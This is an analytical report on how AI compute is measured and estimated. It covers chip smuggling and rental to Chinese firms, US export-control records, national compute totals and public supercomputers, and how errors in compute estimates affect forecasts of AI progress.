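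That range is so wide that the estimate is of limited use for counting China's compute. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, those imported in 2024 alone could amount to anywhere from 1% to about 30% of that figure.

A single case could considerably change the estimate of how many chips are smuggled. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline accompanying The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the sales to China came to more than $7 billion. At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, $7 billion would buy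 140,000 to 280,000 chips, at least as many as the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

These are allegations, and the deals may have taken place over several years. "Sales to China" could also include chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and that Chinese customers used remotely. BIS did not quantify the computing that restricted users obtain through overseas data centers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

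### Chips that leave no record

The license requirements follow security concerns, so BIS knows most about a fairly small part of the world's compute:

| Chips | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| H200s for a data center in China | License application with a list of cloud customers |
| H100s for a Chinese company's German subsidiary | License application |
| 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | License application, if the service continues |
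| An American company's chips in its own data center in Malaysia | Regular reports |
| 500 H100s in London, rented to a Chinese company | Nothing |
| 10,000 H100s in Virginia, rented to a Chinese company | Nothing |
| Google's chips in Nebraska | Nothing |
| Smuggled chips | Nothing, unless investigators find them |

The biggest gap in export-control records is the United States. Nvidia chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Texas enter the country as imports, so they need no American export license. Customs officers record them, but under broad product codes that don't separate AI servers from other computers. With the AI Diffusion Rule gone, most sales to close allies such as Britain and Japan don't need a license either.

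License files also record the chips added to a country's stock but not the chips that owners later retire. If BIS changes which sales need a license, the number of applications will change even if trade doesn't. There will probably be many more applications for sales to Malaysia in 2027 than in 2025, and most of the increase will come from the new rule.

Other governments generally can't see the files. American law keeps license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest, so Malaysia's government may know less about the chips in a Malaysian data center than BIS does. Malaysia has begun to collect its own records. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, EconoTimes reports, and in November its trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by the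 company Speedmatrix were later reexported lawfully. BIS would learn much more by comparing its licenses with Malaysia's permits than either government could alone.

### Objections from companies and host countries

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia face much of the extra work. In August, Wang (2026) expected controls on remote use to increase their compliance requirements (*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). They now have to investigate who owns their customers and may have to wait for a license before expanding. American competitors in the same city can file reports instead of getting a license. A local company could reasonably see this as unfair, especially if it has no Chinese customers.

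Singapore's government responded cautiously. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which two ministries said they "do not condone" companies using a link with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. But the ministries also wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to advanced chips, and they were discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures.

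Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale of the consultancy APAC Advisors pointed out that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to work with both American and Chinese technology, which is getting harder. EconoTimes responds that the rule sets tests for particular shipments and uses, and doesn't appear to require every company in the region to leave the Chinese market. BIS reviews applications case by case, and a data center can still rent several hundred H100s to a Chinese customer without a license.

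Morrison Foerster raises a problem that could affect the quality of the records. It calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". An operator that applies for a license to continue such a rental has to reveal that the rental already exists. If BIS might treat earlier rentals as violations, the operator has a good reason to cancel the contract quietly instead of applying. BIS could get fuller records by promising not to punish operators for past rentals that they declare before the February deadline, at least where the operators relied on BIS's own earlier opinions about cloud computing.

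## What the gaps mean for national AI strategy

The US restricts chip exports partly to limit China's AI compute, so officials can't judge the policy without knowing how much China has. Pilz and colleagues put China at about 15% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset in March 2025. Epoch AI put Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things and each leaves something out, so the gap between them almost certainly doesn't mean that China lost two-thirds of its share in nine months.

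### Why the estimates of China's share differ

Pilz and colleagues counted machines located in China, whoever owned or rented them. Their 15% figure is the share of 16-bit computing speed. In H100 equivalents, the machines in China accounted for 110,000 out of just over 1 million, or no more than 11%.

Coverage may also have inflated the Chinese share. The dataset captured about 20% of China's compute at the end of 2024, judging by IDC's national estimate, which is at the top of the 10% to 20% range for the world. Suppose it captured only 12% of compute everywhere else:

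- China: 11 ÷ 0.20 = 55 units
- Other countries: 89 ÷ 0.12 = 742 units
- China's share: 55 ÷ 797 = 7%

The 12% is an assumption, but it shows how easily the share can change. In the same dataset, China's share was about 40% at the start of 2022, and the researchers don't know whether that peak was real.

Epoch AI's 5% counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips in other countries and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a median estimate for the smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, has estimates for the other two. Adding them one at a time gives:

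| Chips at the end of 2025 | Added (million H100e) | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese companies | 1.05 | 1.05 | 5% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese designers | 0.20 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 1.91 | 9% |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1.03 | 2.94 | 15% |

The share in the last row is 15% again, but it covers compute that Chinese companies can use, about a third of which is outside China. Its match with the figure from Pilz and colleagues is a coincidence.

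The last two additions are very uncertain. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. It asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Its own total, which uses a lower estimate for smuggling, is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute.

A third kind of evidence comes from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarizes an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Customs data can reveal some smuggling, because a shipment missing from one country's records may appear in another's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Around 10% is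 probably the best available estimate of the share of chips physically in China.

### What each figure seems to recommend

A share as low as 5% could be used to argue for keeping export controls, because they are working, or for allowing some sales, because the American lead is large enough. In the table's last row, where the share is 15%, smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of the total. Tighter limits on direct sales would not affect either source, but checks on resellers and cloud customers might.

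The choice of figure also affects how large a proposed sale appears. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200 chips for China. Each counts as one H100e. Delivering them all would increase the compute that Chinese companies legally own by about 20%, but the compute they can use by about 9%. A supporter of the sale would naturally quote the smaller figure.

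Some official analysis already depends on these public datasets. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare American and Chinese AI clusters. They described the Chinese numbers as lower bounds and had too little information to include China in their chart of planned expansion to 2030. The chart shows how fast the US plans to build, but readers can't tell from it whether the US is pulling ahead of China.

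The Institute for Progress also says that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Pilz and colleagues found the same share, but the dataset they used covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity. The 72% figure from customs records is stronger evidence for the claim.

### China's official totals

China publishes a national total for AI compute, but the US does not. The American government has no such figure because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Chinese officials call this total "intelligent computing power" and report it in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

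| Date | Total (EFLOPS) | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry |
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration |

The first two rows almost certainly don't belong to one series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported the ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, and *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reported 788 EFLOPS for six months later. IDC's estimate for the end of 2024, which Pilz and colleagues used as a check, was 725 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is eight times the ministry's figure, so the ministry probably switched to a number format that chips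 process faster. Measured from IDC's estimate, growth in those six months was about 9% instead of nearly 800%.

Different agencies also report different totals for the same month. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the data institute's June total of 2,400 EFLOPS, about 10% above the ministry's. Measured against the data administration's July total, the ministry's June figure implies growth of 12% in a month, while the institute's implies 2%.

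China's official computing total can't show how much smuggling there has been, because the answer depends on how the total is converted into H100e. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, puts the total at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Dividing that by an H100's 16-bit speed gives about 1.6 million chips. But the Chinese machines that Pilz and colleagues found had the 16-bit speed of about 190,000 H100s and counted as only 110,000 H100e, partly because some chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers. At the same ratio, the official total would be about 0.9 million H100e. That is close to Epoch AI's count of legally acquired chips, while 1.6 million would leave room for several hundred thousand smuggled ones.

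The Star's headline claim that China has 6,000 times the compute shown on the Top500 list has a similar flaw. It divides the rated speed of all China's AI chips by the 64-bit test results of the few machines whose owners submitted them. The article estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 by the Top500's standard. That is still about 400 to 700 times the Chinese total on the list, so the list captures very little of the country's compute.

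The Chinese government has more data on the country's compute than it publishes. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a national platform for monitoring and allocating compute had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS (1,370 EFLOPS) by March 2026, about 72% of the country's total. Such a platform could show officials how many machines there are and where they are idle. But the national total excludes the chips that ByteDance and others rent abroad, so planners who rely on it could be missing a third of the compute that Chinese companies use.

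*China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the industry ministry has also set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, four times the July 2026 level. Meeting it requires growth of about 37% a year, whereas the ministry's total grew 177% in the year to June 2026. The target may be cautious, or planners may expect a shortage of chips.

### Counting cloud regions

For countries that publish no total, researchers have tried to build comparable figures from cloud companies' websites. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used their October 2023 survey of cloud regions to sort countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" whose older chips are more useful for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in the public cloud.

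The number of regions was a poor guide to the amount of compute. China had more regions with AI chips than the US (27 to 22), but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the US and none were in China. In the supercomputer dataset, American machines had nearly eight times as many H100 equivalents as Chinese ones.

The OECD used this survey as a pilot for its own work. Thirteen of its member countries had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. More than half had neither. This finding is useful to a government that had assumed its companies could train models on local cloud servers, and the survey cost little to carry out.

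A follow-up in 2025 added three European providers. ITPro reports that the follow-up found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, including 26 in the US, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. China's apparent fall from 27 to 22 is weak evidence of a decline. The number of South American countries counted fell from four to one in the same period, and all four had offered only the V100, a chip from 2017. Cloud companies may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

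The OECD has since automated the method. Its software queries seven cloud companies' systems and grades each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region, by the best chip on offer. The top grade includes both the A100 from 2020 and the B200, which is about eight times as fast. A zone with a handful of B200s gets the same grade as one with 50,000. The OECD acknowledges that the grades don't measure quantity and hopes to add data on energy use and data center capacity.

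### Public compute in the UK, the EU and Canada

The OECD's blueprint warned that no country had a targeted plan for AI compute or data on how much compute it had. Several governments have since made plans, but their data has not improved nearly as much.

The UK had McKinsey's projections of supply and demand but no official figure for business investment in data centers. Meanwhile, the government had built the AI Research Resource. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, considers it, like American and European public supercomputers, useful mainly for science, smaller companies and sensitive state uses. The resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, when xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 chips.

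The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools EU and national funds to buy supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same generation as Nvidia's H100. Pilz and colleagues found computing power equivalent to only 50,000 H100s in the whole EU in March 2025, a seventeenth of what they found in the United States, though they would have missed many private machines. The EU's compulsory energy reports can't show how many AI chips European researchers have access to.

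Canada announced a plan in December 2024 to spend up to C$2 billion on AI compute, after consulting researchers and companies about their needs. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, C$700 million for private data centers and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for compute. At about US$50,000 per chip including networking, C$1 billion would buy roughly 14,000 chips. By comparison, Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

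These governments could tell without a precise count that they couldn't match the hyperscalers, but they lacked a good measure of how much compute their own researchers and companies were already renting, and from where. Suppose a country hosts 100,000 H100e and foreign customers have contracts for 95,000 of them. That leaves 5,000 for domestic users, and a public machine the size of Isambard-AI would double that. If domestic companies also rent 50,000 H100e abroad, the same machine would add less than a tenth to the compute available to domestic users.

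Whether compute providers have spare capacity also affects what a government should buy. India's national AI program gives users vouchers for compute from existing providers. This is quicker than building a supercomputer and works well if the providers have chips to spare. If they don't, vouchers mostly help the holders outbid other customers. A consultation can show that researchers want more compute without showing whether providers have spare chips.

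### Chips that a country can count but not use

A government can inspect and meter the data centers on its territory, but the operators decide who may use the chips, usually through multi-year contracts. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia equal about 90,000 H100e, nearly 17 times the compute of Isambard-AI. They would greatly increase any count of compute in Malaysia without giving Malaysian universities any more to use.

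*人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, breaks compute sovereignty into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which countries' companies supply the chips. A country can do well on the first and badly on the other two. The paper concludes that the right question depends on what a government wants. Local data centers can make supply more secure, for example, but they take up local power, water and land.

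Few countries do well on the second question. In Richardson and colleagues' data on projects outside the US, domestic companies operated only 11% of projects by investment value, or 19% of those with a reported AI purpose. In 26 countries, all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator went to American ones, while in eight it all went to Chinese ones. More than half of the projects had no identifiable operator, so the domestic share may be higher.

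A foreign operator's home government can also intervene. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that access provided by foreign companies can be "conditioned, restricted, or revoked" when politics change. It considers full sovereignty infeasible for most nations. American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that give customers more control over their data. According to a Stanford study described by CIO Dive, these services may bring real improvements but leave buyers dependent on the same companies in the long term.

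A host government has the most bargaining power before construction, when the company still needs land, permits and a grid connection. It could require the company to reserve a share of the chips for local users as a condition of approval. To check compliance, the government would need regular figures on who was using the chips, which neither an electricity meter nor a cloud website provides.

### When a rough estimate is enough

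Many strategic decisions don't depend on exact compute figures. Even ChinaTalk's highest estimate for China, 4.8 million H100e, is about a third of what the five American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close most of that gap. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed expected that chip numbers, if available, would make the American lead in cloud compute look larger.

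Poorer countries have even less need for precise figures. The World Bank's *Compute* had to rely on indirect measures, such as Top500 entries and the power capacity of data centers that rent out space. These put the US share of the world total at roughly 40% to 50%, far below the 75% in the supercomputer dataset. But low-income countries together had less than 0.1% of the rented data center capacity, and their governments can decide whether to subsidize cloud access without knowing which US figure is right.

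Some arguments about export controls also hold despite large errors in the estimates. The Institute for Progress argues that each H200 sold to China deprives the US of more compute than China gains, because the same factories could make faster chips for American buyers. This argument depends on whether factory capacity is scarce, and it would be just as sound if the American share were 60% instead of 75%.

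Agreement between rough estimates can still create false confidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* started from the work that Chinese chips do and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, the same as the count of chips:

- Chips busy with inference at any moment: 237,000 H100e
- Inference chips needed, if 55% are busy: 431,000
- With 128,000 for training: about 558,000
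- Total stock, at 20% utilization of the whole fleet: 2.8 million

The estimate would be 5.6 million chips if utilization of the whole fleet were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%. The method also appears to adjust for idle inference chips twice, in the second step and again in the last. Dividing the 237,000 busy chips directly by 20% gives 1.2 million, and including training would raise that to about 1.4 million. The match with the supply-side count is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right.

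Policies that depend on how much compute a country has require better estimates. To set a limit on H200 sales, officials have to know how much the chips would add to what China already has. To find out whether export controls are slowing China down, they need a consistent series of estimates. If each estimate had a range as wide as ChinaTalk's, China's compute could double between estimates and the ranges would still overlap. Any treaty limiting national compute would face the same problem. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could gather intelligence on one another's compute partly to help verify such agreements, but a limit is of little use if they can't detect a violation smaller than a doubling.

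A country's total compute may be the wrong measure of whether it can train the most advanced models. A country with millions of chips spread over hundreds of sites may be able to serve many users but still struggle to train a model that needs several hundred thousand chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Officials would learn more about a country's ability to train such models from satellite images and grid records of its few largest sites than from a better estimate of its share of global compute.

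## What the gaps mean for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use estimates of compute to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. A typical forecast extends the trend in training compute, then multiplies it by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved. Forecasters call the product effective compute. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result with a quarter of the operations, each operation counts as four. Forecasters also extend the trend in how past models performed as effective compute grew.

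A worked example comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI agents, the length of software task that an agent completes half the time. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the researchers' model, it depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve with the compute that developers spend on experiments. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates in those years, so the model ties one rate to the other:

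- Future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

If compute grows at half its past exponential rate, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, agents manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

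The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the data fit the expected straight line well but flattened somewhat at the top. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on researchers' labor. This assumption rules out a future that some forecasters expect, in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more chips.

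### A wrong level and a wrong growth rate

Suppose a forecaster believes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If there is really twice as much compute today as the forecaster thinks, every milestone arrives early by the time compute takes to double:

- ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.76 years, or about nine months

Now suppose the forecaster has today's level right but assumes compute grows 2.5-fold a year, when it really grows 3.4-fold. After five years, the forecast is too low by a factor of (3.4 ÷ 2.5)⁵, or about 4.7. Compute reaches the forecast's five-year level in three years and nine months.

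| Years ahead | True compute ÷ forecast, if the level is wrong | True compute ÷ forecast, if growth is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

For forecasts more than about two years ahead, an unnoticed change in the growth rate of compute matters more than a stock estimate that is off by a factor of two. If a dataset always shows half the true compute, the forecaster will also underestimate how much compute past models needed, so the errors cancel out and don't affect the predicted dates. The absolute amount of compute matters more when the forecaster compares it with a number from another source, such as a legal threshold.

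Changes in growth are hard to spot as they happen. Epoch AI found that the compute added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, that total compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, includes the surge of 2023. A forecaster who extended the 3.3-fold rate for five years would expect four times as much growth as one who used the 2.5-fold rate.

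There are also reasons to expect compute growth to slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next, and that larger projects take longer to complete.

Market share sets another limit, because a developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share rises. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. A forecaster who tracked only the world total would not anticipate this slowdown.

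### Testing the AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes rapid AI progress through the end of 2027. Its hardware numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimated that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited mainly by packaging and memory. Together these give growth of about 2.25-fold a year, which would bring the total to 18 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated the total at about 20 million, so the forecast was about 10% too low.

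The two definitions are close enough for this comparison. Dean converts chips into H100e by their total processing performance, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A chip that processes 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones counts for twice as much under Dean's definition. Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20 that Nvidia made for China. A million H20s would add 150,000 H100e, less than 1% of the total.

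Whether the chips are running matters more. Dean's total comes from production and shipments, so sales are the natural comparison. But the forecast was 13% to 50% higher than the 12 to 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks were in operation.

The close match also reflects two errors that partly canceled out. Dean's starting level was too high and the growth rate too low. If compute tripled in 2025, the world had about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, but Dean assumed 8.5 million. The forecast error grows with time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page put growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a recent year. At that rate, the total would be about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, whereas Dean's table has 40 million, or 23% less.

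The forecast and the later estimate are not fully independent. Dean used Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency and its estimates of what the large companies owned. Dean also thanked Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, two of the researchers behind the supercomputer dataset, and Epoch AI thanked Dean and Pilz for comments on its 2026 analysis. Agreement about the starting level would therefore be weak evidence. But most of the chips in the 2025 total were sold after Dean had published, so the forecast passed a real test, though only over nine months.

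The forecast for the leading company was also close. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. That gives 1.56 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million.

The largest training runs seem to have fallen well behind Dean's projections of a 10²⁷ FLOP run by May 2025 and a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run by February 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the second projection. The AI Futures Project reviewed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its best guess was that no company had substantially exceeded the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it described its uncertainty as "extremely wide" because companies disclose so little about training compute.

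AI Futures Project also found that 2025 progress on all its quantitative measures combined was about 65% as fast as predicted, even though compute growth was mostly on schedule. Forecasters can therefore predict the world's compute almost correctly and still misjudge AI capabilities by a wide margin.

### The 2030 extrapolation

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the growth of the leading AI supercomputers from Colossus in March 2025 to June 2030. By then, the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They also gave values for the years in between. Readers can check these against Epoch AI's timeline of record sites and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

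| Measure | Extrapolation | Largest sites built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2026 | 500,000 H100e in June | 760,000 H100e in May (Meta Prometheus) |
| Power, 2026 | 600 MW in June | 1,037 MW in November (Amazon New Carlisle) |
| Compute, 2028 | 3 million H100e in June | 3.7 million H100e in January (Meta Hyperion, planned) |
| Power, 2028 | 2 GW in June | 2.3 GW by June (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) |

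The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than the extrapolated 2.5-fold. The comparison is slightly imprecise because Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds for their H100 equivalents in this table.

Power is closer to the trend. If it doubled every year from 600 megawatts in June, it would reach about 800 megawatts in November. Epoch AI's usual margin of error gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle, so the site may not be ahead of the trend.

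The number of chips has been a poor guide. In December 2025, New Carlisle had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Each Trainium2 counts as roughly two-thirds of an H100, so the site held around 700,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation doesn't reach 700,000 until after June 2027. Their trend came mostly from machines with Nvidia chips, and it doesn't hold when a company uses a larger number of slower chips.

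To reach 9 gigawatts in 2030, the largest site's capacity would have to quadruple in the two years after 2028. None of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking of planned capacity exceeds 2.3 gigawatts, but this is weak evidence against the extrapolation because the ranking includes a planned site only after construction has started. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so most of the largest sites of 2030 would not be in the ranking yet.

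A site could also reach the extrapolated 20 million H100e with less than 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the planned Abu Dhabi campus would have that much computing power with only 5 gigawatts, assuming more efficient chips.

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint and thought companies would respond by spreading training runs over several sites. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. If the practice spreads, the size of a company's largest building will no longer indicate how large a model it can train. Forecasters would need the company's total compute instead, which they can't measure from satellite images without knowing which sites the company uses.

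### What the totals leave out

A company can change what it does with its chips without buying any more. Dean estimated that the leading company used 40% of its compute for training runs and 4% for research experiments in 2024, and forecast shares of 20% and 35% for late 2027. Over that period, the company's total compute would grow 60-fold and its compute for experiments more than 500-fold.

Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best guess, and even its starting point of 4% for experiments and 40% for training is in doubt. Those shares are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. The two sets of figures may be based on different definitions of an experiment and a training run, and OpenAI has not published data that would settle the question.

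*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model in which the pace of AI progress depends on research compute, not on total compute:

- Pace of progress = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^½

With this exponent, a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace of progress. Raising the research share from 20% to 40% speeds up progress by 41%, as much as doubling the number of chips. In the paper's calibration, total compute takes six months to double. The developer could change the research share much faster, and sales records and satellite images would not show the change.

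Inference capacity is also easy to underestimate, because H100e figures don't include memory, which matters a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain than estimates of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to estimate that developers needed four times less compute each year for the same capability, with a 95% interval from one to ten. Epoch AI puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from four to six. Multiplying the two central estimates gives 20-fold growth in effective compute:

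- Changing only the estimate of training compute: 16-fold to 24-fold
- Changing only the estimate of algorithmic progress: 5-fold to 50-fold

Perfect data on training compute would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty. Compute and algorithmic progress may also be linked. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured efficiency gains may result from larger compute budgets, because some improvements help much more at large scale. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that changed only the compute trend would overestimate AI progress.

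Forecasters also rely mainly on released models to learn what a given amount of compute can achieve. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, outsiders will underestimate what its compute has produced. Dean expected companies to delay releases in this way in 2027, once models became useful enough to speed up research. Internal use is already growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

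### How well compute predicts capability

The strongest recent evidence that compute drives capability comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the leading models of the study's first and last periods, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry were worth a factor of only 7.5.

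Across all 809 models, however, training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach the same modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Compute is therefore much more useful for predicting what the best model can do than for predicting who can match last year's models.

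The study also roughly shows how much an error in estimating compute matters. Ten times as much training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. If a forecaster predicted a score of 50% but had underestimated compute by a factor of two, the actual score would be about 56%.

The result for the best models is less certain than the result for all models because it depends on comparing just two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the comparison relies on an outside estimate.

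*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) includes newer models, with open-weight releases through March 2026. It estimates the score developers can attain after further training, given the compute they used to train the original model. This attainable score follows a smooth curve that rises with compute and then levels off. A forecaster can use the curve to estimate what score is possible with a given amount of compute, though a particular model may do considerably worse.

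*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training compute no longer determines the capability of the most advanced models. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. This doesn't contradict Mertens and colleagues' finding that more training compute helps. But a forecast based on training compute alone will miss gains from using more compute for inference, and the MMLU-Pro data end in early 2025, so they are of little use for estimating how large those gains have since become.

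### Whether public estimates are enough

Forecasters arguably already have most of the compute data they need. One of them predicted the world's total compute to within about 10%, and chip sales provide an update every quarter. Better data also would not reduce the largest uncertainty. AI Futures Project writes that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and points out that anyone can track capabilities directly by testing models.

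This case is convincing for forecasts of the whole industry over several years. It is much weaker for a government that wants to know whether one company is about to pull ahead, because compute can become concentrated without the total changing. Suppose a developer uses 1.6 million of the world's 16 million running H100e and rents another 1.6 million from a competitor. The developer immediately doubles its compute, while the world total stays the same. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate of fourfold a year, doubling would have taken six months.

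A country could do the same with its own companies. In Dean's forecast, China's share of the world's compute stays at around 13%, but the share that goes to developing advanced AI in China rises from 2% to 12%, as the country combines its chips in a single national effort. Export records and chip counts would show almost nothing unusual.

Some rapid changes do become public. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its reported compute costs for the second quarter were $5.6 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, and a company that grew as fast but planned to stay private could have left far less evidence.

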